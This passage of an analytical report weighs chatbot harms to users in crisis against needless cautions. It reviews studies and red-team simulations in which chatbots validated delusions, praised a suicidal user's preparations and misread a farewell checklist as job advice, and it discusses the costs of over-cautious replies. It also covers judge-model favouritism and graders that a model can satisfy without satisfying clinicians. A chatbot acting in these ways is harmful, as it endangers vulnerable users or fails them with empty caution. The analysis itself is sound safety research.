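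These ratings suggest that a deployer should test replies for particular kinds of user and can't rely on users to supply all the missing context. They don't show how much more likely an injury is, since a drop from 5 to 3 could correspond to twice the risk or 50 times. A judge that has just read a list of hardships may also mark down almost any answer, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human experts. The profiles mostly described lasting circumstances, such as income and debt, so the study provides little evidence about someone who becomes suicidal from one day to the next.

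### Whether people in crisis get worse replies

For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) compared replies to crisis messages with replies to ordinary ones. They took 2,044 user messages from public mental health datasets, and a language model sorted these into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group. Five chatbot models answered each message three times. The same language model graded every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write. These are the shares that got the worst grade:

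| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | No crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0.11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 0.08% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 0.38% |

Messages about suicidal thoughts were 2 to 27 times as likely as ordinary messages to get a harmful reply, depending on the model, and messages about self-harm were 6 to 60 times as likely. About 14% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about risky behaviour were harmful, as were about 3% of its replies to messages about violent thoughts, although the test had only about 20 messages of each kind. None of the five models gave a harmful reply to someone having a panic attack or similar anxiety crisis.

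The ratios are not exact, because the worst grade meant different things in different groups. A reply to a suicidal user could get it for dismissing the user's distress, while a reply to an ordinary message could get it for wrongly assuming a crisis. The rates also come from models without a finished product's safeguards. Even so, the lowest rate for suicidal messages, 0.35%, is 35 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the illustrative service. Not every reply with the worst grade would count as a severe output, but the assumed rate may be too low for a model without safeguards.

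Many of the bad replies would have been sensible if the user had meant something else. One user had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini responded as if the user were leaving a job, and suggested handing over projects and scheduling an exit interview. This advice would have helped someone who was resigning, and was dangerous only because of the user's likely condition. A test made up of ordinary conversations would therefore never have counted it as a failure.

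### Supportive replies that make things worse

In longer conversations, the user's condition and the chatbot's replies can affect each other. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. In these loops, a chatbot behaves in a way that would support most people but reinforces a particular user's illness. For instance, if a user with psychosis sees hidden messages everywhere, the chatbot might agree that a coincidence is meaningful.

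The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking agreement, playing down symptoms or getting help with a risky plan. A language model played each of the 30 users three times with each of nine chatbot models, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers instructed it to stay in character and try to draw out unsafe replies. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

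Simulated users with psychosis or mania got the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder got the least concerning. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly lower concern scores, so the aims alone did not produce the bad replies. Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania and psychosis.

Scores varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the minimum, and GPT-5 came next at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok's.

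A reviewer for *Nature Medicine*, which published the study, believed the loops were real but thought the study's first version had not proved it. The reviewer points out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that a chatbot might get worse over time whatever the user writes. The researchers responded with two experiments. They first took the earliest reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and replaced the user message before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. Then they kept the user's original message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a better one. The replies that followed were also less concerning, for at least five turns.

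The first experiment is good evidence that these chatbots respond to the user's condition and don't just get worse as conversations get longer. The second suggests that one early correction helps a little. The average difference over those five turns was about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a deployer could not count on a single good reply to fix a conversation.

Another reviewer warned against treating all validation as harmful. Therapists routinely validate the feelings of patients with psychosis without necessarily challenging the beliefs behind them. A chatbot that became cold whenever a user sounded deluded would avoid reinforcing the delusion but might drive the user away. It should instead accept that the user is frightened without agreeing that, for example, the neighbours are spying on them.

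### The most extreme stage

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbot replies did not get steadily worse as a user's crisis deepened. The study started from 18 reported cases of psychological harm involving chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A language model turned these into 2,160 scenarios by changing the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. It also wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. Four chatbot models replied, and a judging model decided whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

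| Model | Stage 1: improved / worsened | Stage 4: improved / worsened | Stage 5: improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% / 20.8% | 93.0% / 6.9% | 92.1% / 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% / 50.9% | 67.8% / 31.7% | 51.1% / 47.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9% / 41.2% | 48.5% / 25.5% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Euryale | 26.0% / 54.9% | 26.8% / 60.5% | 7.2% / 86.5% |

From stage 1 to stage 4, replies from GPT-5, Gemma and Llama improved as the crisis became more obvious. More than half of all harmful replies came in the first two stages, when users only hinted at their distress. At stage 5, GPT-5 did about as well as before, but Gemma, Llama and Euryale did much worse. Euryale had done poorly throughout, and at this stage nearly nine in ten of its replies made the situation worse.

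Only the homicide scenarios have a stage 5, and homicide was among the subjects that the models handled worst. The drop may therefore reflect the subject as much as the severity. It is also not evidence of how the models respond in the last stage of a suicidal crisis, because the suicide scenarios end at stage 3. In those scenarios, 91.9% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, while 58.7% of Euryale's worsened it.

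The early failures are probably more relevant to most deployers. In one scenario, a user at stage 3 of a suicidal crisis had set up automatic bill payments, written down passwords and prepared a folder for a niece. Gemma called this practical and brave. A user who is quietly putting their affairs in order may be in as much danger as one who writes "I want to die", but the signal to the chatbot is less clear.

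The user's lasting traits had less effect on the replies. Older users had 23.5% lower odds of a helpful reply than other adults, and children had slightly better odds. The researchers estimated that age, sex and income together explained 3.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the model, the type of harm and the stage explained 96.1%. Age can still matter, because the same bad reply may do more damage to a 13-year-old than to an adult. A model also can't adapt to a trait that the messages barely reveal.

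McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared commercial chatbots using a questionnaire that tests whether people can recognise good responses to someone who is suicidal. According to a summary by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, the chatbots varied substantially, and some failed to recommend urgent help when the risk was high. Together with the simulations, these results suggest that a deployer should test mild, moderate and extreme risk separately, because a model that handles moderate risk well can still fail when the risk is mild or extreme.

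### Companion apps and general assistants

Many companion and role-play services use Euryale, a modified version of Meta's Llama. On average across all six conditions, 25.8% of Euryale's replies improved the situation, compared with 86.7% of GPT-5's. The gap makes sense, since a model adapted to stay in character will tend to go along with whatever the character is told. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the model without a companion app, which could add safeguards.

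The comparison is less clear in Liao and colleagues' tests, which did use public chatbots, because the general assistant Grok 4.3 recognised most crises but still responded badly in most conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 are also both general assistants, yet the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues found a very large gap between them. A product's label is therefore a weak guide to its safety. Companion apps may still carry more risk overall, because they attract lonely people and encourage them to stay for months, and none of these tests measures the effect of that.

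### How far to trust simulated users

Several of these tests were designed to find failures, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. In *MHSafeEval*, a simulated client that failed to provoke a harmful reply could revise its approach up to five times. It eventually succeeded 91% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model, and even a fairly mild harm counted as success. Real people in distress don't rewrite their messages to make a chatbot fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers behind the *Nature Medicine* audit work, likewise warns that the audit's findings do not estimate how often concerning conversations normally occur.

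Simulations can also make chatbots look too safe. The audit stopped after ten turns, while some users in the lawsuits exchanged thousands of messages. According to Morrin and colleagues, many multi-turn tests use only five turns, although harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They cite a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed more stable. A five-turn test could have missed this difference.

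Simulated users may also describe their state of mind more clearly than real users do. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, note that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Someone who sounds incoherent may be in no danger. In the 2,160 scenarios, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user got worse regardless of the chatbot's replies. The scenarios can therefore test how a chatbot responds to a deepening crisis, but not whether it could have prevented one.

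Judging models also make errors. In the audit, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of chatbot replies. The judging model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.49, while the clinicians' scores correlated with each other at only 0.41. The model was therefore about as good as one more clinician, which is a low standard when clinicians disagree so much. In *Between Help and Harm*, the judging model came within one point of a human expert's grade 84% of the time, while two human experts came that close to each other 95% of the time. An error of one point has little effect on an average but could easily change a harmful-reply rate of 0.35%.

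Judge models may also favour models from the same developer. Claude did best in the audit scored by an Anthropic model, and GPT-5 did best in the simulation judged by an OpenAI model. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, Claude's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still lower than any other model's score in the original audit, so favouritism might explain part of Claude's lead but probably not all of it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not run a similar check, but favouritism towards GPT-5 would not explain why Gemma congratulated someone for preparing to die.

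Most of the models in the audit are now out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, and the audit's comparison of older and newer models suggests that current ones would generally do better. The results for Gemma, Llama and Euryale may stay relevant for longer, because anyone who has downloaded these models can keep using them and a small companion service has little reason to switch if its users are happy.

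Even a better simulation cannot measure the chance of injury, because simulated users cannot be injured. Morrin and colleagues propose studying people instead. Researchers could ask users after a conversation how certain they feel of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue and, later, how they slept. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to later hospital admissions and self-harm. A deployer could then replace the invented multiplier of 100 with a measured one, at least for injuries that occur often enough to estimate their rate.

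## Combining severity and frequency into a decision

Suppose the illustrative service, with 10 million users, can switch its crisis classifier to a stricter setting. Severe outputs would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 a week, but needless cautions would rise from 2 million to 2.5 million a week, so the average user would see one every four weeks instead of every five. To choose a setting, the deployer could compare the expected harm of each, look the risks up in a table, give extra weight to failures that affect many people at once, or set a hard limit.

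### Expected harm

The stricter setting removes one severe output and adds 500,000 minor failures with a weight of 1 each:

change in weekly expected harm = 500,000 − severity weight

The setting is worth adopting if one severe output counts for more than 500,000 needless cautions. The weights worked out earlier include some above this break-even point and some below it.

| Basis for the weight | Severity weight | Adopt the stricter setting? |
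|---|---|---|
| Scale for dangerous scientific questions | 20 | No |
| Life-years, ten minutes of distress per caution | 123,000 | No |
| Money, one cent per caution | 1.42 million | Yes |
| Life-years, ten seconds of distress per caution | 7.4 million | Yes |

The service's other break-even weight, 1.33 million, is the weight at which severe outputs and needless cautions do equal harm in total. At a weight of 1 million, needless cautions do more harm than severe outputs, but the stricter setting still lowers the total from 3.5 million to 3 million. A deployer should therefore compare the severe outputs each change prevents with the cautions it adds. If an even stricter setting prevented only another 0.25 severe outputs a week and added another million cautions, its break-even weight would be 4 million, and a deployer with a weight of 1 million should not adopt it.

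If one in 1,000 severe outputs leads to a death, the stricter setting prevents a death about every 19 years and adds 500 million needless cautions for each death prevented. At one cent each, those cautions cost $5 million, well below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. The setting stops being worthwhile if avoiding a caution is worth more than 2.8 cents. If people take two seconds to read each caution, they spend about 32 years reading for every death prevented. Someone who dies at 17 loses about 70 years of life, so the setting would still be worthwhile even if all that reading time counted as lost life.

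A deployer that is unsure how much distress a needless caution causes should average the possible amounts of distress before dividing to get the weight, because this counts the harm it actually expects. Suppose a needless caution is equally likely to cause ten minutes or ten seconds of mild distress. The average is about five minutes, which gives a weight of only about 240,000. A deployer could easily make the mistake of averaging the two possible weights, 123,000 and 7.4 million, which gives about 3.8 million and favours the stricter setting.

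### Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a table that turns a frequency grade and a severity grade into a priority. A typical one for the service might look like this:

| Frequency | Trivial harm | Serious harm | Fatal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: over 1 in 1,000 conversations | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | Low | Medium | High |
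| Rare: under 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Medium |

Needless cautions occur in 1% of conversations and do trivial harm, so the matrix rates them "medium". Severe outputs occur in 1 in 133 million conversations and can be fatal, so they are also "medium". Under the stricter setting, cautions rise to 1.25% and severe outputs fall to 1 in 400 million. Both stay in the same cells, so the matrix gives the deployer no reason to prefer either setting.

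Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed how badly a matrix's ranking can fail to reflect the underlying numerical one. People widely believe that it does reflect it, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). For example, a two-by-two table might measure frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. It would rate a risk "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise.

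- A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets "medium". Its expected harm is 0.065.
- A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 gets "low". Its expected harm is 0.14.

In Cox's example, frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and every risk the table rates "medium" is smaller than every risk it rates "low". A deployer would do better choosing at random. The example depends on worse failures happening less often, which is also true of chatbot failures. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) works through another of Cox's cases, in which a table from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

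Cox also proved that choosing the colours carefully can't fix the problems with a matrix. He set some modest conditions, including that every "high" risk must be larger than every "low" one, and that a small increase in a risk can't move it straight from "low" to "high". A matrix that meets all his conditions has to rate the whole bottom row and the whole left column "low". The bottom row covers frequencies down to zero, so even its cell for fatal outcomes includes some negligible risks. The service's matrix would therefore rate both severe outputs and needless cautions "low", and these are the two problems the deployer is trying to weigh.

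Tenfold steps on both axes make a matrix much better, because risks with equal expected harm then lie along its diagonals. But the expected harm of two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 100, and the stricter setting cuts severe outputs by only a factor of three, so a matrix is too coarse for choosing a threshold. It is a reasonable way to sort a long list of problems before anyone has measured them.

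Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a method of listing the ways a product can fail, often calculate a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each grade runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection grade means the failure is hard to notice before it does damage. A deployer might give severe outputs 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 8 for detection, since harm that builds up over a long conversation is hard to spot. It might give needless cautions 2, 10 and 4. Multiplying the three grades gives 80 in both cases. Changing either detection grade by one would break the tie, even though the service has 1.3 million needless cautions for every severe output.

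Like the short scales used in AI testing, these grades hide how large the real differences are. The stricter setting also leaves both numbers at 80, because the occurrence grade can't go below 1 for severe outputs or above 10 for cautions. The detection grade is still useful, because a deployer that can't see a kind of failure in its logs should worry about it more than the measured frequency alone would justify.

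### Large and linked losses

Expected harm treats one accident that kills 100 people as exactly as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Rules for hazardous industries often treat the single large accident as worse. Their usual tool is the frequency-number curve, which plots *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, against *N*. Two lines commonly divide the diagram into an intolerable region, a broadly acceptable one, and a region between them where the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains. A line has the form:

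*F* = *C* / *N*ᵃ

*C* is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and *a* sets the slope. Suppose *C* is one accident in 10 years. If *a* is 1, the line allows an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 1,000 years. If *a* is 2, it allows such an accident once in 100,000 years. A steep line therefore favours designs that can't kill many people at once, even if they kill more people in total.

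Such lines can give odd results even without a steep slope. With *a* at 1, a plant that stays just under the line for every number of deaths up to 100 passes with about 0.5 expected deaths a year, while a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 900 years fails with 0.11.

A chatbot can cause a lot of harm at once because every user talks to the same model. If the service's severe outputs are independent errors that average 1.5 a week, it will have a week with 10 or more only about once in 4,700 years. A second service might normally have none, but in one week out of 100 run a faulty update that produces a severe output in 1 of every 100 crisis conversations. That week has 150 severe outputs. Both services average 1.5 a week over the long run, so they have the same expected harm.

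Updates can change behaviour on this scale. OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 cut inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. An update with the opposite effect would multiply them by three to five. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model far too flattering. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that updates made ChatGPT more dangerous for her daughter.

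Linked failures are also harder to find by testing and monitoring. A deployer that monitored the second service for a year would have a 59% chance of seeing no severe outputs. The rule of three doesn't help, because it assumes that failures are independent. Thirty thousand crisis conversations without a severe output are strong evidence about the model version that was used, but only weak evidence about the next version.

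Linked failures are easier to contain. If the deployer gives each update to 10% of users for the first week, a faulty one causes about 15 severe outputs instead of 150, provided somebody notices them. Starting with 1% of users reduces the average to 1.5, but there is a 22% chance that the faulty update causes none that week and the deployer releases it to everyone.

Extra aversion may change the choice about the stricter setting, depending on which failures the setting prevents. If it prevents one independent error in a typical week, the break-even weight stays at about 500,000. But the classifier is separate from the model, so it might keep working when an update goes wrong. Suppose the stricter setting blocks 100 of the 150 severe outputs in each bad week, which is also one a week on average. If the deployer raises each week's number of severe outputs to the power of 1.2, to reflect a mild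 aversion to large losses, the break-even weight falls to about 167,000.

The case for this aversion is weaker for chatbots than for chemical plants. An explosion can overwhelm local hospitals and destroy a neighbourhood, while the victims of a faulty chatbot update would be scattered across many countries. Each family's loss is the same whether or not other families are bereaved that week. Ten deaths from one update would damage public trust more than ten spread over a decade, but protecting that trust does not justify as many extra deaths as a steep line would allow. Staged releases and independent safeguards are still worthwhile because they reduce expected harm as well as the harm done in the worst week.

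### Hard limits

A literal zero-risk rule would forbid any setting that could produce a severe output. It would forbid both of the service's settings, so it is no help in deciding between them. It would also forbid every other chatbot, since no test can show that a failure rate is zero, and crisis hotlines, since a tired volunteer can say something harmful.

A milder rule is always to choose the setting with fewer severe outputs, however many minor failures it adds. A deployer following it would keep adopting stricter settings until the chatbot answered hardly anything that mentioned sadness or death. Even then, the chatbot might not have the fewest severe outputs, because some refusals are dangerous too.

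Hard limits make more sense when they apply to conduct, such as "never encourage a user to die," than when they apply to probability, such as "no more than one severe output per 200 million conversations." Surgery has both kinds of limit. A surgeon must never operate drunk, whatever the benefit to the patient, but a hospital only has to keep infections below some rate, because no amount of care would bring them to zero.

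A limit on conduct gives the developer a clear training target and gives reviewers a clear definition of a fault. It also stops the model from reasoning its way to an exception, but the fault can still happen. Such a limit suits messages like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy. It works badly for dangerous information and for comforting replies that become harmful only over a long conversation, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what to forbid.

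The service presumably forbids encouragement of suicide under both settings, so the limit on conduct doesn't decide between them. The decision is about how much to spend on making the model and its filters obey the limit more reliably. A limit on probability could decide it. A maximum of one severe output a week would rule out the current setting and permit the stricter one, while a maximum of two would permit both and leave the deployer to compare their expected harm. (Regulators in other industries set numerical limits of this kind.)

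### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

Each of these rules implies an answer, often unstated, to whether enough small harms can outweigh a death. Under the expected-harm formula, they can. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case against adding up harms this way. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes it from his book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

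Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People have to object on their own behalf, so a million viewers can't combine their disappointment into one large complaint. Each viewer would lose 15 minutes of football, and Jones's complaint is stronger than any of theirs.

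Applied directly to the service, this reasoning favours the stricter setting however many needless cautions it produces, because no individual's irritation is comparable to a death. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted, perhaps not quite seriously, that most people would agree about Jones. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now says it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea of justifying our actions to others. This is a bigger problem for the theory than for the Jones example, which many people find convincing without the theory.

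A stronger reply is that Jones is already in agony, while the deployer is exposing users to a risk of harm. Televising a World Cup requires enough building and electrical work that a few people will predictably be injured, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the broadcast wrong. If a small risk of death gave a person as strong a complaint as Jones has, people would have to give up most ordinary activities.

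In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross uses speed limits to argue that enough small harms can together outweigh a death. Most people think it would be wrong to let one person die to relieve a vast number of people of fairly minor headaches. But a much lower speed limit would save many lives, and we keep the higher one mainly because slow driving is inconvenient. Norcross argues that if convenience for millions of drivers can justify some deaths, relief from enough headaches can too.

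He also argues through a chain of comparisons that enough headaches are worse than one death. One death is less bad than some number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those is less bad than some number of slightly lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to find a step where no number of the lesser harms is worse than the greater one, or deny that "worse than" is transitive. For a chatbot, the chain could run from a death through lasting injury, months of psychosis and a week of fear to a needless hotline notice.

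On this view, some number of needless cautions outweighs a death, and the deployer has to work out whether 500 million is enough. The most serious objection to the driving argument concerns who bears the risk. Most people who benefit from fast roads also face the danger on them, and may reasonably accept both. The service's severe outputs fall mainly on the 0.15% of users in crisis, while nearly all the people spared a needless caution are in no danger. There is some overlap, since fast cars also kill children who can't drive, and people in crisis also use chatbots for ordinary tasks. But the difference still makes the speed limit a poor model for this choice.

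Alex Voorhoeve tries to keep what is plausible in both positions. Many people would save a large number of strangers from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one from death rather than spare any number a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgments with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps:

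1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

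He justifies the fourth step in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) by appealing to what people may decently want for themselves. Someone who would otherwise be bedridden for life could understandably prefer their own cure to a stranger's survival, but nobody could decently put avoiding a hotline notice ahead of a stranger's life.

Voorhoeve's principle therefore supports the stricter setting, as long as the extra cautions are only annoying and the deployer treats the death as a claim rather than a remote risk. If even 1 in 500,000 of the extra cautions drove away someone in crisis and did as much damage as a severe output, the stricter setting would cause as many severe failures as it prevented. The people driven away would have claims as strong as anyone's, so they would also count on Scanlon's view. A deployer could therefore resolve more of the decision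 by studying how its cautions affect distressed users than by choosing between the two philosophers.

Critics usually object that Voorhoeve's view is inconsistent. Suppose one safeguard would prevent a death, a second would prevent 1,000 cases of lasting psychosis, and a third would spare 100 million people a day of distress. If psychosis is relevant to death, and a day of distress is relevant to psychosis but not to death, the second safeguard beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Privitera's *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2017) argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this cycle creates. Mann's *The relevance view* defends the approach against Patrick Tomlin's related charge that it breaks plausible rules of consistency.

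A deployer that compared settings only two at a time could go round such a cycle forever. Comparing all the available settings at once avoids this, but the deployer would still need a reason for its choice. Even so, a theory that gives strange results with three options may be a fair guide to a choice between two.

Johann Frick would judge the two settings by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Philosophers call this approach *ex ante*, and Frick defends it in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with cases such as mass vaccination. A vaccine can be in every child's interest beforehand even if it is certain to fail or injure a few of them. An *ex post* view is based instead on the harms people end up suffering, so the complaint of a child who dies can count against the whole programme.

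For the service, the *ex ante* answer depends on what the deployer knows about its users. If nobody can tell who will be in crisis, the stricter setting lowers each user's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 190 million and gives them 2.6 extra needless cautions a year. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the protection is worth about 7 cents a year to each person, so a reasonable user could accept or refuse the trade. If the deployer knows which 15,000 users are in crisis that week, the stricter setting lowers each of those users' risk of death that week by about 1 in 15 million, which is worth about 95 cents. Everyone else gains nothing and sees one extra caution every 20 weeks. Frick's approach follows the strongest individual claim, so in this second case it clearly favours the stricter setting.

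That dependence on knowledge is one of the main objections to *ex ante* views. Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that they make irrelevant information about personal identity morally significant. The same people die whether or not the deployer can identify them beforehand, and a deployer could weaken their claims by choosing not to find out who they are. On a service as large as ChatGPT was in August 2025, the same setting would prevent between three and four deaths a year. Without it, those deaths are close to certain even though no one can name the victims, and the low risk to each user would be little comfort to their families.

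*Ex post* views have the opposite fault, because it is hard to justify ordinary risky activities under them. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems right for chatbots. A deployer owes a justification to the family of someone who dies, and saying that the risk was tiny is a much better justification if the deployer had also done what it reasonably could to find the people in danger.

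### Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should weigh harm. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people send Claude similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 user in 1,000, or 1 in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

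The exercise is an informal version of the expected-harm calculation. For example, 1,000 people might ask for a checklist for putting their affairs in order. Most would be retired, ill or just organised, but perhaps five would be planning suicide. Refusing would fail 995 people and might leave the other five more alone. Giving the checklist without comment could help the five prepare to die. Asking what prompted the request, before or along with giving some general help, would take the 995 only a moment to answer and would give the five a chance to say more. Thinking about the whole group can therefore lead to a better reply than a strict or permissive one.

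Askell and colleagues list the factors that should affect how much a potential harm counts, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether the user consented, and how vulnerable those involved are. Claude should take more care in consumer products, where vulnerable people are more likely to be present, than with developers who use the model directly. Unhelpful replies also have downsides, and Claude should never treat one as "an automatically safe choice". The factors have no assigned weights, so two people could apply them faithfully to a consumer product and still disagree.

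The constitution also contains hard constraints, on matters such as mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse material, which Claude must obey whatever the arguments against them. These constraints don't cover encouraging suicide, which falls under Claude's general judgment about harm. But when life is at risk, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information, even if a company using the model has told it to stick to other subjects. Askell and colleagues are wary of broader rules. They worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it to care more about "covering myself" than about the user. If they are right, training Claude to give needless hotline notices could make its other replies worse, as well as briefly irritating users.

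OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI listed preventing serious harm to users and protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as separate goals, and acknowledged that its goals could conflict. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. The Spec thus combines hard limits with weighing, as the constitution does. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, the nearest match to Anthropic's vulnerability factor. OpenAI has separate principles for users under 18, with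 extra care around suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and finds that OpenAI's red lines have not changed. The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this risks paternalism. For most users, that is a good argument against needless cautions, but it is less persuasive in a suicidal crisis, when someone may ask for something very different from what they would want a day later. The Spec partly allows for this by letting the model raise considerations that a user would care about on reflection.

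Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. Whether to use the stricter setting is a difficult case, and neither company has published how many needless cautions it would accept to prevent one severe output. Their decisions still imply limits on that number. If a deployer knows these figures, compares expected harm and rejects the stricter setting, it has put the severity weight below 500,000.

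## Detecting distress and what caution costs

A stricter setting does the most good and annoys the fewest people if it applies only to users in distress. The deployer therefore has to find those users among millions who are fine, then decide how to respond to each one.

### How many users show signs of distress

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations. It covers suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance, which is an attachment to the chatbot that leads users to neglect their relationships, obligations or well-being.

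| Signs in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in poor replies in real use | Score on hard tests | Fall in poor replies, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The real-use figures and the test scores compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. The clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o.

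ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000, with some people in both groups. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* made the first calculation, but also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That rate comes from deliberately hard conversations, so the everyday rate should be much lower. In May 2026 OpenAI called such conversations uncommon but gave no new percentages. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI claimed over 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. If the 0.15% still holds, that is at least 1.5 million people a week.

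The clinicians found less improvement than the automated tests measured. On psychosis and mania, the share of replies that failed the automated test dropped from 73% to 8% in seven weeks, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies, even though they compared the new version with an older model. They may have rated different conversations from those in the automated test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the automated grader applies rules that OpenAI wrote and also uses to train the model, and a reply can follow those rules without satisfying a psychiatrist.

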